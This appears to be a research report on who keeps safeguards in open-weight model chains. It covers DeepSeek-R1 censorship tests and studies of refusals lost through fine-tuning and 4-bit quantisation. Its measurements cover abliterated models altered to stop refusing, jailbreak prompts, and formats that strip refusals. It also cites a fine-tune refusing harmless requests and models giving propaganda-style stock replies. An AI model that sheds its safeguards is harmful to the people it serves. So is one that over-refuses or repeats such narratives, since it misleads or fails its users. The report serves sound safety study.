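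One fine-tuner thought a model might treat men and women differently but saw no need to report it. The fine-tuner reasoned that people already knew "what is being introduced" because the dataset and the original model were both public, and that "there might be people who are doing it for specific things", but didn't name any. A developer of distilled models left checking to users, and his documentation told those who cared about quality to "re-check" it in their own application.

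That advice is sound in part, because a publisher can't test every possible use, but the same developer could have done some of the work he left to his users. He tested models much more thoroughly when he made them for a particular customer, and ran only standard benchmarks on open models. He believed that benchmarks for bias and false answers existed, but said his company was concentrating on efficiency first.

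Others left the work undone because they didn't know how to do it. A developer on an academic team said that people who build models "are not necessarily trained for this task". On another team, the company's ethics staff tried to provoke offensive output and helped write the section on risks, the only section the developers had not written. Readers also discouraged both developers. The first never received a comment on the section about bias and limitations, and the second found that most people thought such a section was good but unnecessary. Readers who find what they need rarely write to say so, but a publisher who hears nothing may well conclude that nobody depends on the information.

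These interviews are the best available evidence about people who publish open weights. The questions were about documentation in general, so the answers don't show whether the publishers expected a model's refusals to survive their changes. They also don't show how many of the downloads ended up on home computers.

### Runtimes and front-ends

No published study seems to have interviewed the maintainers of programs such as Ollama, llama.cpp or Open WebUI. The closest is *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, for which Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 public discussions about security on Hugging Face and GitHub, including some about Ollama and other programs that people run at home. They read a sample of 753 discussions and counted the problems and solutions in them.

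| Where it belongs | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The system and its software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 |
| The model | 164 | 33 |
| The data | 77 | 6 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers treat models as "immutable black boxes" and work around their flaws. Even the 33 solutions for models mostly changed prompts and templates or filtered the model's output. The table doesn't show that the other problems with models went unsolved, because a change in one part often fixes a problem in another. For example, when someone showed that a doctored image could deceive a model, the proposed fix was stricter input checks in the surrounding software. Most people who use a model lack the means to retrain it, so working around its flaws may be their only choice.

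In a few of the discussions, developers tell users which tasks are the users' responsibility. In a thread about BERTopic, a program that sorts documents by topic, developers explained that language models have no built-in mechanism for keeping sensitive information secret, and that users could "try to build in guardrails". One suggestion for securing Ollama itself was to run its container without administrator rights. Maintainers may see their own program's security as their responsibility and the model's behaviour as someone else's. That would fit Widder and Nafus's findings, but a handful of threads can't establish it, and the people who post in them are not always maintainers.

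### How reasonable expectations leave a gap

A safeguard can go missing without anyone being careless, as in this invented example. A company trains a model to refuse requests for help with self-harm, tests it, and advises deployers to add filters for young users. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model to write better fiction, assumes the refusals are unchanged, and advises users to test the result for their own purposes. A runtime developer makes sure the runtime loads the file correctly, and leaves the content of the replies to the model and the application. A contractor then uses the fine-tuned model to build a homework helper for a school, choosing it because the original model comes from a well-known company with a good reputation for safety.

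Nobody in this chain has checked whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, and further training can weaken refusals. The school has no filter either. The contractor assumed from the company's reputation that safety had been handled, although the company had said that deployers should add a filter.

*LAAF* (2026), a proposal for dividing accountability in applications built on language models, says that none of the parties involved has a complete view of how the system behaves or of its risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that finally uses an AI system may not know about a risk. Its suppliers may have withheld the information, probably for commercial reasons. The suppliers may not know that they created the risk. Or the risk may appear only when someone uses several parts together.

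Ollama's default template for imported models leaves out the system prompt. This could create a risk that the model's maker and the runtime's author both miss, even if each tests their own part.

Better information would not be enough if people also base their decisions on guesses about each other. Suppose the contractor thinks there is a 90% chance that the hobbyist tested the refusals, and the hobbyist thinks there is a 90% chance that whoever builds an application will test them. If each skips the test for that reason, neither of them does it, and both estimates are wrong because they don't account for the other person reasoning the same way.

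The same arrangement makes it hard to find the cause when something goes wrong. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which few organisations keep good records and each can plausibly blame another. Maps of who supplies whom could help, but existing ones concentrate on large companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, but its searches began with 36 major model providers and drew mainly on news articles, press releases and company blogs. These sources are unlikely to mention a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model.

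None of these studies followed a single model from its maker to a finished local application and found a safeguard missing for this reason. The gap is an inference from separate interviews in which people at different points in the chain each said they expected someone else to act. The school can also end up with several layers of protection if the company, the hobbyist and the contractor all add safeguards because they don't trust one another.

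### When is it reasonable to rely on a supplier?

Developers can reasonably reply that they can't check everything and shouldn't try. Widder and Nafus accept that a project would run poorly if everyone did everything. In Gao and colleagues' survey, more than four in five developers said they lacked the staff to deal with AI failures. A large company can also test a model far better than most of the model's users can. Someone who asks a model twenty harmful questions at home will probably learn less about its refusals than they would from reading its maker's test results.

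Even a model's reputation is some reason to trust it, because popular models get more scrutiny. In the discussions that Nguyen and colleagues collected, original models had an average of 2.55 security reports each, compared with 1.69 for models derived from them. Google's Gemma 2B had 80 discussions on Hugging Face, and one of its fine-tunes had three. Original models may have more reports because they have more users, but more users also means more people who might notice a fault. The same figures are a reason not to extend that trust to a fine-tune, which few people may have examined.

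*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants in an industry meeting on software supply chains found it hard to choose trustworthy models from other companies, and often relied on agreements with those companies and on internal checks. An individual who downloads a stranger's fine-tune usually has no agreement beyond the licence, and may not know how to check the model.

Developers have the most reason to rely on a supplier who has tested the model and says what the tests cover. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cybersecurity model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, comes close to providing this. The model's developers state that they gave it no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-following training, and that they didn't train it to resist attempts to trick it. They strongly recommend adding a filter, and report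 that the model together with Llama Guard rejected 99% of malicious test requests. They also put a system prompt in the chat template, which improved safety in their own tests, and note that users can override it.

Someone who builds an application with this model can reasonably rely on the 99% figure if they also install Llama Guard and expect similar requests, but not if they only load the weights into a runtime, because Llama Guard doesn't come with the weights. A developer who sees "Llama" in the name and assumes that Meta has taken care of safety makes a mistake that the report explicitly warns against. The model's developers disclosed what was missing, but the warning protects only people who read it and act on it. Some users of open models skip the documentation altogether. A publisher of models for creative writing told Tang, Li and colleagues that his users often ask on Discord,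 a chat service, what a model does and whether there is anything else they should know.

Responsibility could therefore depend on what each person can do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends dividing it according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while leaving the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the system. In the school example, the company is best placed to train refusals and test them. Only the hobbyist knows what the extra training involved, so the hobbyist should repeat the tests or say clearly that nobody has. The runtime's author can warn users when a model has no template. The contractor has to decide on the filter, because nobody else in the chain could have known that the users are children.

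The company still has to test its model, even though the contractor will test the homework helper. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a way for application developers to test safety, warns that such methods could shift the burden away from model makers, and recommends them only in addition to the makers' own tests. The two kinds of test can find different faults. The company can try thousands of harmful requests on the bare model, and the contractor can check what happens when a twelve-year-old uses it with the school's prompt and settings.

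## Does running DeepSeek's model locally remove its censorship?

Most evidence about where people think restrictions are located comes from remarks about something else, but in January 2025 many people argued about this question directly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company's app would not discuss subjects that the Chinese government restricts, such as the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Some people concluded that a downloaded copy of the model would discuss them.

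A ban on discussing Tiananmen is censorship rather than a safeguard, because it protects nobody from harm. But a company can enforce it in the same places as a safety rule: the model's weights, a system prompt or a filter on its servers. The ban is easier to test than a safety rule, because a question about 1989 is harmless and most people can recognise an evasive answer.

### Why people believed it

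Some users believed that DeepSeek's censorship existed only in its application and went away when they ran the model locally. TechCrunch, a technology news site, called this "an idea floating around" in *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*. In forum threads from the same period, some commenters stated it as fact, and others replied that their own local copies had refused to answer. The threads don't show how many people held or disputed the belief.

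The app's behaviour made the belief reasonable. For *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, a *Fortune* report, Meyer (2025) asked R1 about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The app began to type out information about the massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" instead. It did the same when asked about the treatment of the Uyghurs, a minority in the Xinjiang region. To a user, this looks as if the model answers and something else removes the answer, so it is natural to think that the answer would stay if the model ran without that other component.

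That reasoning is right about the filter. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes such a filter on the official service. After each round of conversation, the service compares the user's query with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which reviews them against eleven standards, including compliance with local policies and laws. The service uses that review to decide whether to retract the exchange. This system probably deleted the answers Meyer saw, though the description doesn't mention Tiananmen. The paper's safety section also includes results from April 2025, so people arguing about the app in January couldn't have read it.

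The mistake in this reasoning is to assume that the filter is the only restriction. One deleted answer shows that the model answered that question once. It might still refuse other questions, and those refusals are hard to notice when the filter blocks the same subjects, because ordinary users of the app can't turn it off to check.

Some people were also unsure where their model was running. One forum commenter described a relative's supposedly local copy, which printed part of the word "Tiananmen" and then deleted everything it had written. Other commenters recognised this as the hosted service's behaviour, and the original commenter added a note that the copy probably wasn't local.

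### The early tests

Journalists soon tested the belief. The technology magazine *WIRED* tried DeepSeek in DeepSeek's app, on servers run by the company Together AI, and on one of the magazine's computers. TechCrunch reported *WIRED*'s findings and added a quick check of its own. Meyer tried a distilled model on a laptop. Earlier that January, a technology blogger had asked DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, in three settings each, a question about 1989 and whether Xi Jinping is a good president.

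| Tester | Model | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's app and website | Began answers about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, then deleted them |
| Meyer | Distilled model with 8 billion weights | MacBook Pro | Answered both, but declined to say whether Xi had done anything bad |
| *WIRED* | DeepSeek-R1 | App, Together AI and its own computer | Found censorship in both the application and the training |
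| TechCrunch | DeepSeek, version not given | Groq | Answered about the Kent State shootings, but not about Tiananmen |
| Blogger | DeepSeek-V2 | Laptop, with Ollama | Answered both questions |
| Blogger | DeepSeek, version not given | DeepSeek's website | Declined both |
| Blogger | DeepSeek, version not given | Nebius, a European host | Refused the question about 1989 and gave an official-sounding reply about Xi |
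| Blogger | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Laptop, with Ollama | Answered both |
| Blogger | Qwen, version not given | Alibaba's website | Answered about 1989, but gave an error message about Xi |
| Blogger | Qwen, version not given | Nebius | Answered both |

TechCrunch called its test local, but it used Groq, a hosted service. TechCrunch also described a copy on Together AI's servers as "locally run". *WIRED* saw that copy's reasoning include a note that the model should "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution. Both results still count against the belief that running the model locally removes its censorship, because neither Groq nor Together AI was running DeepSeek's app. But they don't establish what happens on a personal computer, since a host can add its own system prompt or filter.

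Meyer's comparison of the app with a laptop changed both the filter and the weights. The app ran the full R1, while the laptop ran a much smaller model that DeepSeek had made from another developer's model. Meyer told readers that the laptop model was a distillation, but many people who repeated such results did not.

The blogger's comparison has a similar problem. The laptop was running DeepSeek-V2, while the website was probably using V3, which DeepSeek had already released. The blogger concluded from these answers that censorship happened "in the cloud layer". The Qwen results fit that conclusion fairly well, since only Alibaba's own service blocked a question. But the DeepSeek results don't fit it, because DeepSeek's model also refused on Nebius, whose data centres are in Finland and France and which had no obvious reason to block a question about 1989.

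These testers each asked only a few questions, and a model can answer a question once and refuse it the next time. They could show that a restriction existed in some setting, but a single answer couldn't show that a model had no restrictions.

### Ten thousand questions

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested R1 on a much larger scale in *R1dacted*. They drew up 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but that China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had archived. They collected questions about the topics from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write more.

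They then removed every question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe or harmful. This step mattered because an existing public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects contained so many requests for harmful material that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, censored about 83% of the prompts. A tester who gave those prompts only to R1 would have mistaken many ordinary safety refusals for political censorship.

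Finally, the researchers kept only the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030. For 97.3% of them, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China. It openly refused the other 2.7%. The researchers had discarded every question that R1 answered properly, so these figures describe only the form that the censorship took, not how often it happened.

A second test, using 30 new questions written by GPT-4.1 on each of the 96 topics, gives a better idea of how often R1 censors its answers. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics, and more than 90% on 86 topics. The lowest rate was two thirds, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to a famine around 1960.

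The stock replies are easy to miss. When the researchers asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and looked forward to reunification. A user watching for "I can't answer that" would count this as an answer. While programmers were publishing versions of R1 that they called uncensored, China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) pointed out that Chinese state propaganda aims at "guiding public opinion" as well as removing information, so a model that talks freely about a subject may still be following the official line.

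### Did the censorship come from the weights?

Naseh and colleagues attribute their findings to the downloadable model and state that they ran all their experiments on open-weight models. They ran the distilled models on their own GPUs and accessed DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, but they don't say whose computers ran R1 itself. If they used DeepSeek's own API for R1, a filter there could have affected the results.

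That interface did have a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested it on 646 politically sensitive topics in February and March 2025, and it sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. In *R1dacted*, by contrast, R1 produced an empty reasoning section followed by a fluent paragraph or a polite refusal, as one would expect from trained behaviour. This is good but indirect evidence that the censorship comes from the weights.

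More direct evidence comes from the United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the centre ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's interface, so DeepSeek's filter couldn't have affected the answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the three models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in an unflattering comparison. That is a reason for caution about the size of the gap, but it wouldn't explain why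 the models repeated the official line with no DeepSeek service involved.

When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it refused at once. When Meyer asked the app almost the same question, it typed out information about the massacre before the filter removed it. The difference is hard to explain, but the app may have given the model different instructions, or the model may have varied from one attempt to the next. People who watched the app in January saw R1 at its most willing to answer, which probably strengthened their belief that the weights contained no censorship.

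### Many people were running a different model

R1 has 671 billion weights. Even quantised to 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 335 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes at the same precision. Most people who ran "DeepSeek-R1" at home were therefore running one of six distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples.

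This explains much of the confusion in the forums. One user would post a full account of the 1989 massacre as proof that local copies were uncensored, and another would post a refusal from a different local copy. Several commenters pointed out that the small models were Qwen or Llama with extra training. Others replied that the files and the beginners' tutorials all called them DeepSeek, so most users could hardly be expected to know.

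Naseh and colleagues gave all 10,030 questions to the six distilled models. Each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or roughly 15 to 30 questions, most of them about Tiananmen. Users who ran a distilled model at home and reported that it answered without censorship were right about their own copy, but they had learned very little about R1.

Other researchers found much more censorship in distilled models. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) tested Qwen-based versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights and reported that they refused politically sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. In more than 44% of their replies to sensitive prompts, the models skipped their reasoning without openly refusing. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) also found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party in a model with 70 billion weights. The paper calls this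 model "DeepSeek-R1-70B", but DeepSeek's only R1 model of that size is a distilled version of Llama.

The choice of questions may account for part of the disagreement. Most of the questions in *R1dacted* came from social media and covered 96 topics, while the prompts that drew refusals in *Steering the CensorShip* often concerned controversial historical events or criticism of political leaders. The papers also counted different things. A reply that answers the question but skips the reasoning is a sign of suppression in *Steering the CensorShip* but would not count as censorship in *R1dacted*. Different chat templates or sampling settings could also matter. The distilled models seem to be much less restricted than R1 on most questions, but someone who asks about Tiananmen could easily get the opposite impression.

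The confusion persists in research too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues for the claim that R1's censorship "transfers to models distilled from it", but they found hardly any in the six distilled models that DeepSeek released. The claim may come from a separate experiment in their paper, in which they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model censored 82% of 200 other questions about Taiwan when trained with 10 of these answers, and 95.5% with 30.

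A small model can thus learn censorship from very few censored examples, but the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used probably contained very little censorship. More recent work by CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, fits this explanation. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT distilled a new model from one of DeepSeek's and asked both about the Uyghurs. The new model said evidence showed that the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities", and the original did not acknowledge this.

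### What was right and what was wrong

The belief combined a correct claim about DeepSeek's service with a mistaken one about R1's weights.

| What a person was using | DeepSeek's service filter | Restrictions from training |
|---|---|---|
| R1 in DeepSeek's app | Present | Strong |
| R1 on another company's servers | Absent, though the host may add its own | Strong |
| R1 on the person's own hardware | Absent | Strong |
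| A distilled model on a laptop | Absent | Usually weak, but tests disagree |

For some other models, the belief that running a model locally removes its censorship was nearly correct. Naseh and colleagues gave the same 10,030 questions to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and found only 13 clear refusals. The version on Alibaba's website was much stricter, so most of the restrictions seemed to be in the service and would not apply to a local copy. However, the researchers had chosen the questions because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would look freer than R1 on this set.

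People who were glad to lose DeepSeek's filter may not have known that DeepSeek's published standards for it also cover self-harm, weapons, drugs, fraud and false medical advice. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. The filter reduced the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, but raised the share of questions that got a bare rejection from 5.6% to 27.3%.

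On HarmBench, the set of harmful requests that Zhou and colleagues used, R1 scored 35.0% for safety without the filter and 89.3% with it. DeepSeek attributes much of the low score to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, which are less alarming than requests for weapons. Even so, someone who installed R1 to get an honest answer about 1989 still had a model with the political training but without most of the protection against harmful answers. DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service build a similar filter, and a person running it at home would have to do the same.

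### Later Chinese models

In May 2025, DeepSeek released the next version of R1, R1-0528, which was more restricted. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that R1-0528 consistently answered politically sensitive questions with standard government phrases. By the end of the year, it was still the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

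Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answers differently depending on the language of the question. When CAISI asked in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly as many as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The original R1 varied less. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions into Chinese, it censored 99.6% of them, and in Farsi it still censored 61%. Tests of a local model only in English may therefore lead to conclusions that don't hold when it is used in Chinese.

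In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. DeepSeek refused about 36% of them in Chinese, and about 22% of its answers were completely inaccurate. GPT-4o refused none. Pan and Xu used APIs, so filters may have caused some of the refusals, and they warn that the public apps may behave differently. When they tried services by hand, they found that a company could also delete a whole conversation or suspend an account, which nobody can do to a person who runs the weights at home.

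Strong restrictions were still common in open-weight models in 2026. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5 as heavily censored, with honesty scores below 30% on questions about restricted subjects. Alibaba's earlier QwQ refused few questions, so a user who learned in 2025 that Qwen models were fairly open when run locally could be wrong about a newer one.

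*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts about various political claims. Most of the Chinese models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often with factually grounded claims critical of China than with comparable harmless claims. The exception was GLM 5.2, the model that Hugging Face ran on its own servers to analyse the break-in of July 2026. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to what a particular download will do.

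Quelle and colleagues accessed all the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting each one. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, the hosting company blocked 55 of 200 prompts. Someone who mistook those blocks for the model's own refusals would expect a downloaded copy to be more restricted than it is, which is the opposite of the mistake people made in January 2025.

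## Does a model's safety training survive fine-tuning and compression?

Many people run a version of a model that somebody has changed since its maker tested it. Chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, according to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* Other people download fine-tunes, which may also be quantised. Because safety training changes a model's weights, it is still natural to assume that every copy with the model's name has it. Developers who rely on the original maker's reputation make the same assumption.

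### How training produces refusals

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add one through further training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer, then adjusts the first model's weights so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. Direct preference optimisation uses the comparisons to adjust the weights without training a second model. If people prefer a refusal over a reply that explains how to make a bomb, both methods make the model more likely to refuse such requests.

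Safety training changes how likely a model is to give certain replies, and those probabilities come from the same weights that the model uses for recipes and computer code. Later changes to the weights can therefore affect safety training, which isn't stored in a separate file. Kaya notes that refusal also depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. A model usually continues as it began, whether with "I can't help" or with an answer.

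Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again to make a new set of example replies more probable. If the examples are all helpful answers about programming, the training never rewards refusing, and the adjustments may weaken the model's refusals by accident. The finding that harmless training data can do this goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites that paper as the starting point for its measurements.

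Quantisation slightly changes nearly every weight, without using new training examples. At 4 bits, the software rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. This can change whether a model refuses a request. Suppose a model has a 51% probability of starting its reply with a refusal and a 49% probability of starting with an answer. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it refuses every time. If rounding moves two percentage points from refusing to answering, it answers every time. Under sampling, the same rounding would only reduce the chance of a refusal from 51% to 49%. The same shift would hardly affect a request that the model refuses with 95% probability, under either decoding method.

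Rounding could turn an answer into a refusal as easily as the reverse. We can therefore expect some of a quantised model's borderline decisions to change, but there is no reason in principle to expect the model to be less safe.

### Measurements of public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, measured how much safety behaviour public fine-tunes had lost. They took four popular models from a January 2026 list of small models on Hugging Face and collected 2,688 versions derived from them. A keyword search for training and safety terms narrowed these to 1,298. A language model then checked whether each model card described the task, the training method, the data and any safety measures. The researchers chose a varied set by hand from the better-documented models.

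The main comparison covers versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Each version's safety score is the percentage of harmful prompts it did not comply with, averaged over five test sets. The original Llama scored 55.8, so it complied with about 44% of the prompts before any fine-tuning. The original Qwen scored 64.0. The table gives the change from the original score in whole points, and a minus sign means the fine-tune complied more often.

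| Fine-tune | Original | Purpose | Safety note on the model card | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | Following instructions | No | +6 |
| APIGen-FC | Llama | Calling software functions | Yes | −1 |
| Abliterated | Llama | Refusing less | Yes, announcing the change | −2 |
| CyberXP Agent | Llama | Assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2 |
| code-instruct | Llama | Programming | No | −3 |
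| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | Calling software functions | No | −6 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | Conversation | Yes | −14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | Calling software functions | Yes | +18 |
| DynaGuard | Qwen | Checking content against rules | Yes | 0 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | Following instructions, trained on harmful data | No | −3 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | Programming | No | −13 |

Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that average includes Meta's version from before instruction training, which scored 17 points below the original. Without it, the average loss for the seven fine-tunes is about 3 points. The Qwen group gained 0.7 points. Most of these fine-tunes kept roughly the safety behaviour of the original, but two lost a lot of it. One of these was an ordinary programming model, whose users would have had little reason to expect the change.

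Qwen3-1.7B-FC showed the biggest improvement in complying with fewer harmful requests. But it also became much more likely to refuse harmless ones, which the safety score doesn't measure. It accepted about 17% of the harmless requests in three test sets designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, while the original Qwen accepted about 46%.

The small changes in score are weak evidence that safety training survived. The "abliterated" Llama, which its publisher had altered to stop it refusing, lost only 2 points, and the Qwen model trained on harmful data lost only 3. These losses may be small partly because Han and Takahashi ran every test with a system prompt that told the model to refuse unsafe requests. Someone who runs the same files without such a prompt could see a larger loss.

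The scoring was also noisy. Three language models judged each reply, and in a later stage of the study all three agreed on only 22% of replies. The researchers used the majority verdict, which is better than relying on one judge, but differences of two or three points could easily come from noise in the judging.

Larger models showed no consistent loss either. On average, four versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.4 points higher than the original on safety, and four versions of Qwen3.5-27B scored 2.3 points lower. But the Llama versions scored 8 points lower on separate tests about help with cyberattacks, so a model can become less likely to refuse one kind of request even when it still refuses others.

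These averages don't describe fine-tunes in general, because the researchers deliberately picked a small, varied group of well-documented models. Publishers who document their work may also train more carefully, in which case typical fine-tunes would do worse.

### Did safety notes go with safer behaviour?

A safety note on the model card was a poor guide to how safely a model behaved. The publisher of Aegis-SFT-DPO trained it on a content-safety dataset and mentioned safety on the card, yet it lost more safety than any other fine-tune in the table. Vikhr-Instruct had no safety note and became safer.

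Excluding the model whose card announced the removal of refusals, the five fine-tunes with safety notes gained 0.3 points on average, and the five without lost 3.7. The modest apparent advantage of the models with notes depends on Qwen3-1.7B-FC. Without it, the other four lost 4.2 points on average. Han and Takahashi conclude that the notes are a poor basis for predicting a model's behaviour. Ten models are too few to show a reliable link in any case.

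The safety notes also referred to different things. One described human oversight of a cybersecurity tool, which does not directly affect what the model will refuse. Only 147 of the 1,298 cards that passed the keyword search documented any safety aim or measure, even though the search favoured cards that mentioned safety or training.

Refusals lost in fine-tuning may be recoverable. Han and Takahashi computed an adapter, a small addition to the weights, from the original model and applied it to that model's fine-tunes without retraining them. The adapter raised the Llama group's average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original's 55.8, and reduced the group's acceptance of harmless requests by about 2 points. However, the scores from two of the three judges, each taken alone, showed no safety gain. An organisation that uses the adapter would still have to test the result, as Han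 and Takahashi recommend.

### What 4-bit copies do

Someone who downloads a quantised copy of an original model, with no fine-tuning, has less reason to worry, although the risk depends on the format. Three studies from 2026 compared quantised models with their originals.

Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, using 4-bit copies made with llama.cpp and with mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers six models with up to about 7 billion weights, in several formats. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) covers eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, in NF4, a format built into Hugging Face's software.

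| 4-bit format | Study | Models | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M (llama.cpp) | Kadadekar | Six models | Refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points, with a language model as judge |
| Q4_K_M (llama.cpp) | Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | No shift in either model |
| mlx-lm default | Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.2 points more harmful replies when the reply had already begun to comply |
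| mlx-lm default | Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Complied with 10.3 points fewer jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying |
| mlx-lm default | Kaya | Qwen3-4B | No significant shift |
| NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | Eight models | Harmful compliance up by 2.6 points on average |
| AWQ and GPTQ | Kadadekar | Eleven copies of the six models | Refusals fell by 12 to 68 points in seven copies, with little or no loss of quality |

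The results for Q4_K_M are reassuring, and they matter most to people who use llama.cpp or software built on it. But Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after a wider set of safety checks, and warns against treating the format as safe for every model. Lower precision was riskier. With the same language model as judge, the largest change in refusals was 8 points for a 3-bit format and 16 points for a 2-bit one. By Kadadekar's other measure, refusals fell 14 points in one 3-bit copy.

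The AWQ and GPTQ results show that knowing a model is "4-bit" is not enough to tell whether its safety training survived. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 68 points in GPTQ, but Abbas and colleagues found a drop of only 0.4 points in NF4. The two studies detected refusals differently, which could explain part of the difference but hardly all of it. When a language model judged the responses in Kadadekar's study, the largest changes were still 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. A badly made copy can also behave differently from others in the same format. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B failed so completely that it was excluded from the study.

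People often check whether a compressed model still writes well and assume that its refusals have survived too, which is the practical danger Kadadekar's title refers to. In the seven AWQ and GPTQ copies, the quality scores did not reveal the loss of refusals. The members of r/LocalLLaMA who pooled their results on quality would probably have missed such a loss too.

### Why two 4-bit copies can differ

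Kaya's main experiment helps to explain why the studies disagree. It tested whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding weakens refusals. Kaya shuffled the actual rounding errors and applied them to the original weights. The shuffled errors were the same size as the real ones, but on average they barely changed the models' behaviour. Reversing the real errors reversed their effect, and applying them at half strength produced a smaller change in the original direction.

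The effect of quantisation on safety training depends on which weights the rounding moves and in which direction, and this differs between methods. Neither the number of bits nor a general measure of quality predicted the effect. Kaya concludes that people have to compare each quantised copy with its original.

The safer-looking result for Llama-3.2-3B fits this explanation. Its mlx-lm copy complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The rounding had made the model more likely to refuse requests in general, without making it better at recognising harm.

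Studies of quantisation can also find changes that aren't there. Abbas and colleagues describe the measured change as the true change plus any change in the detector's errors. A detector that misses the same share of refusals in both versions will make a real change look smaller, but it won't show a change where there is none. A false change can appear when quantisation alters how a model words its refusals, because the detector may then recognise a larger share of them in one version than in the other.

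Their first detector looked for phrases such as "I can't" but did not recognise the curly apostrophes that one family of models used. After correcting it, they measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. Checking against human judgements reduced this to 3.6 points. Harmful compliance rose less, by 2.6 points, because a reply can fail to refuse without helping someone who wants to do harm.

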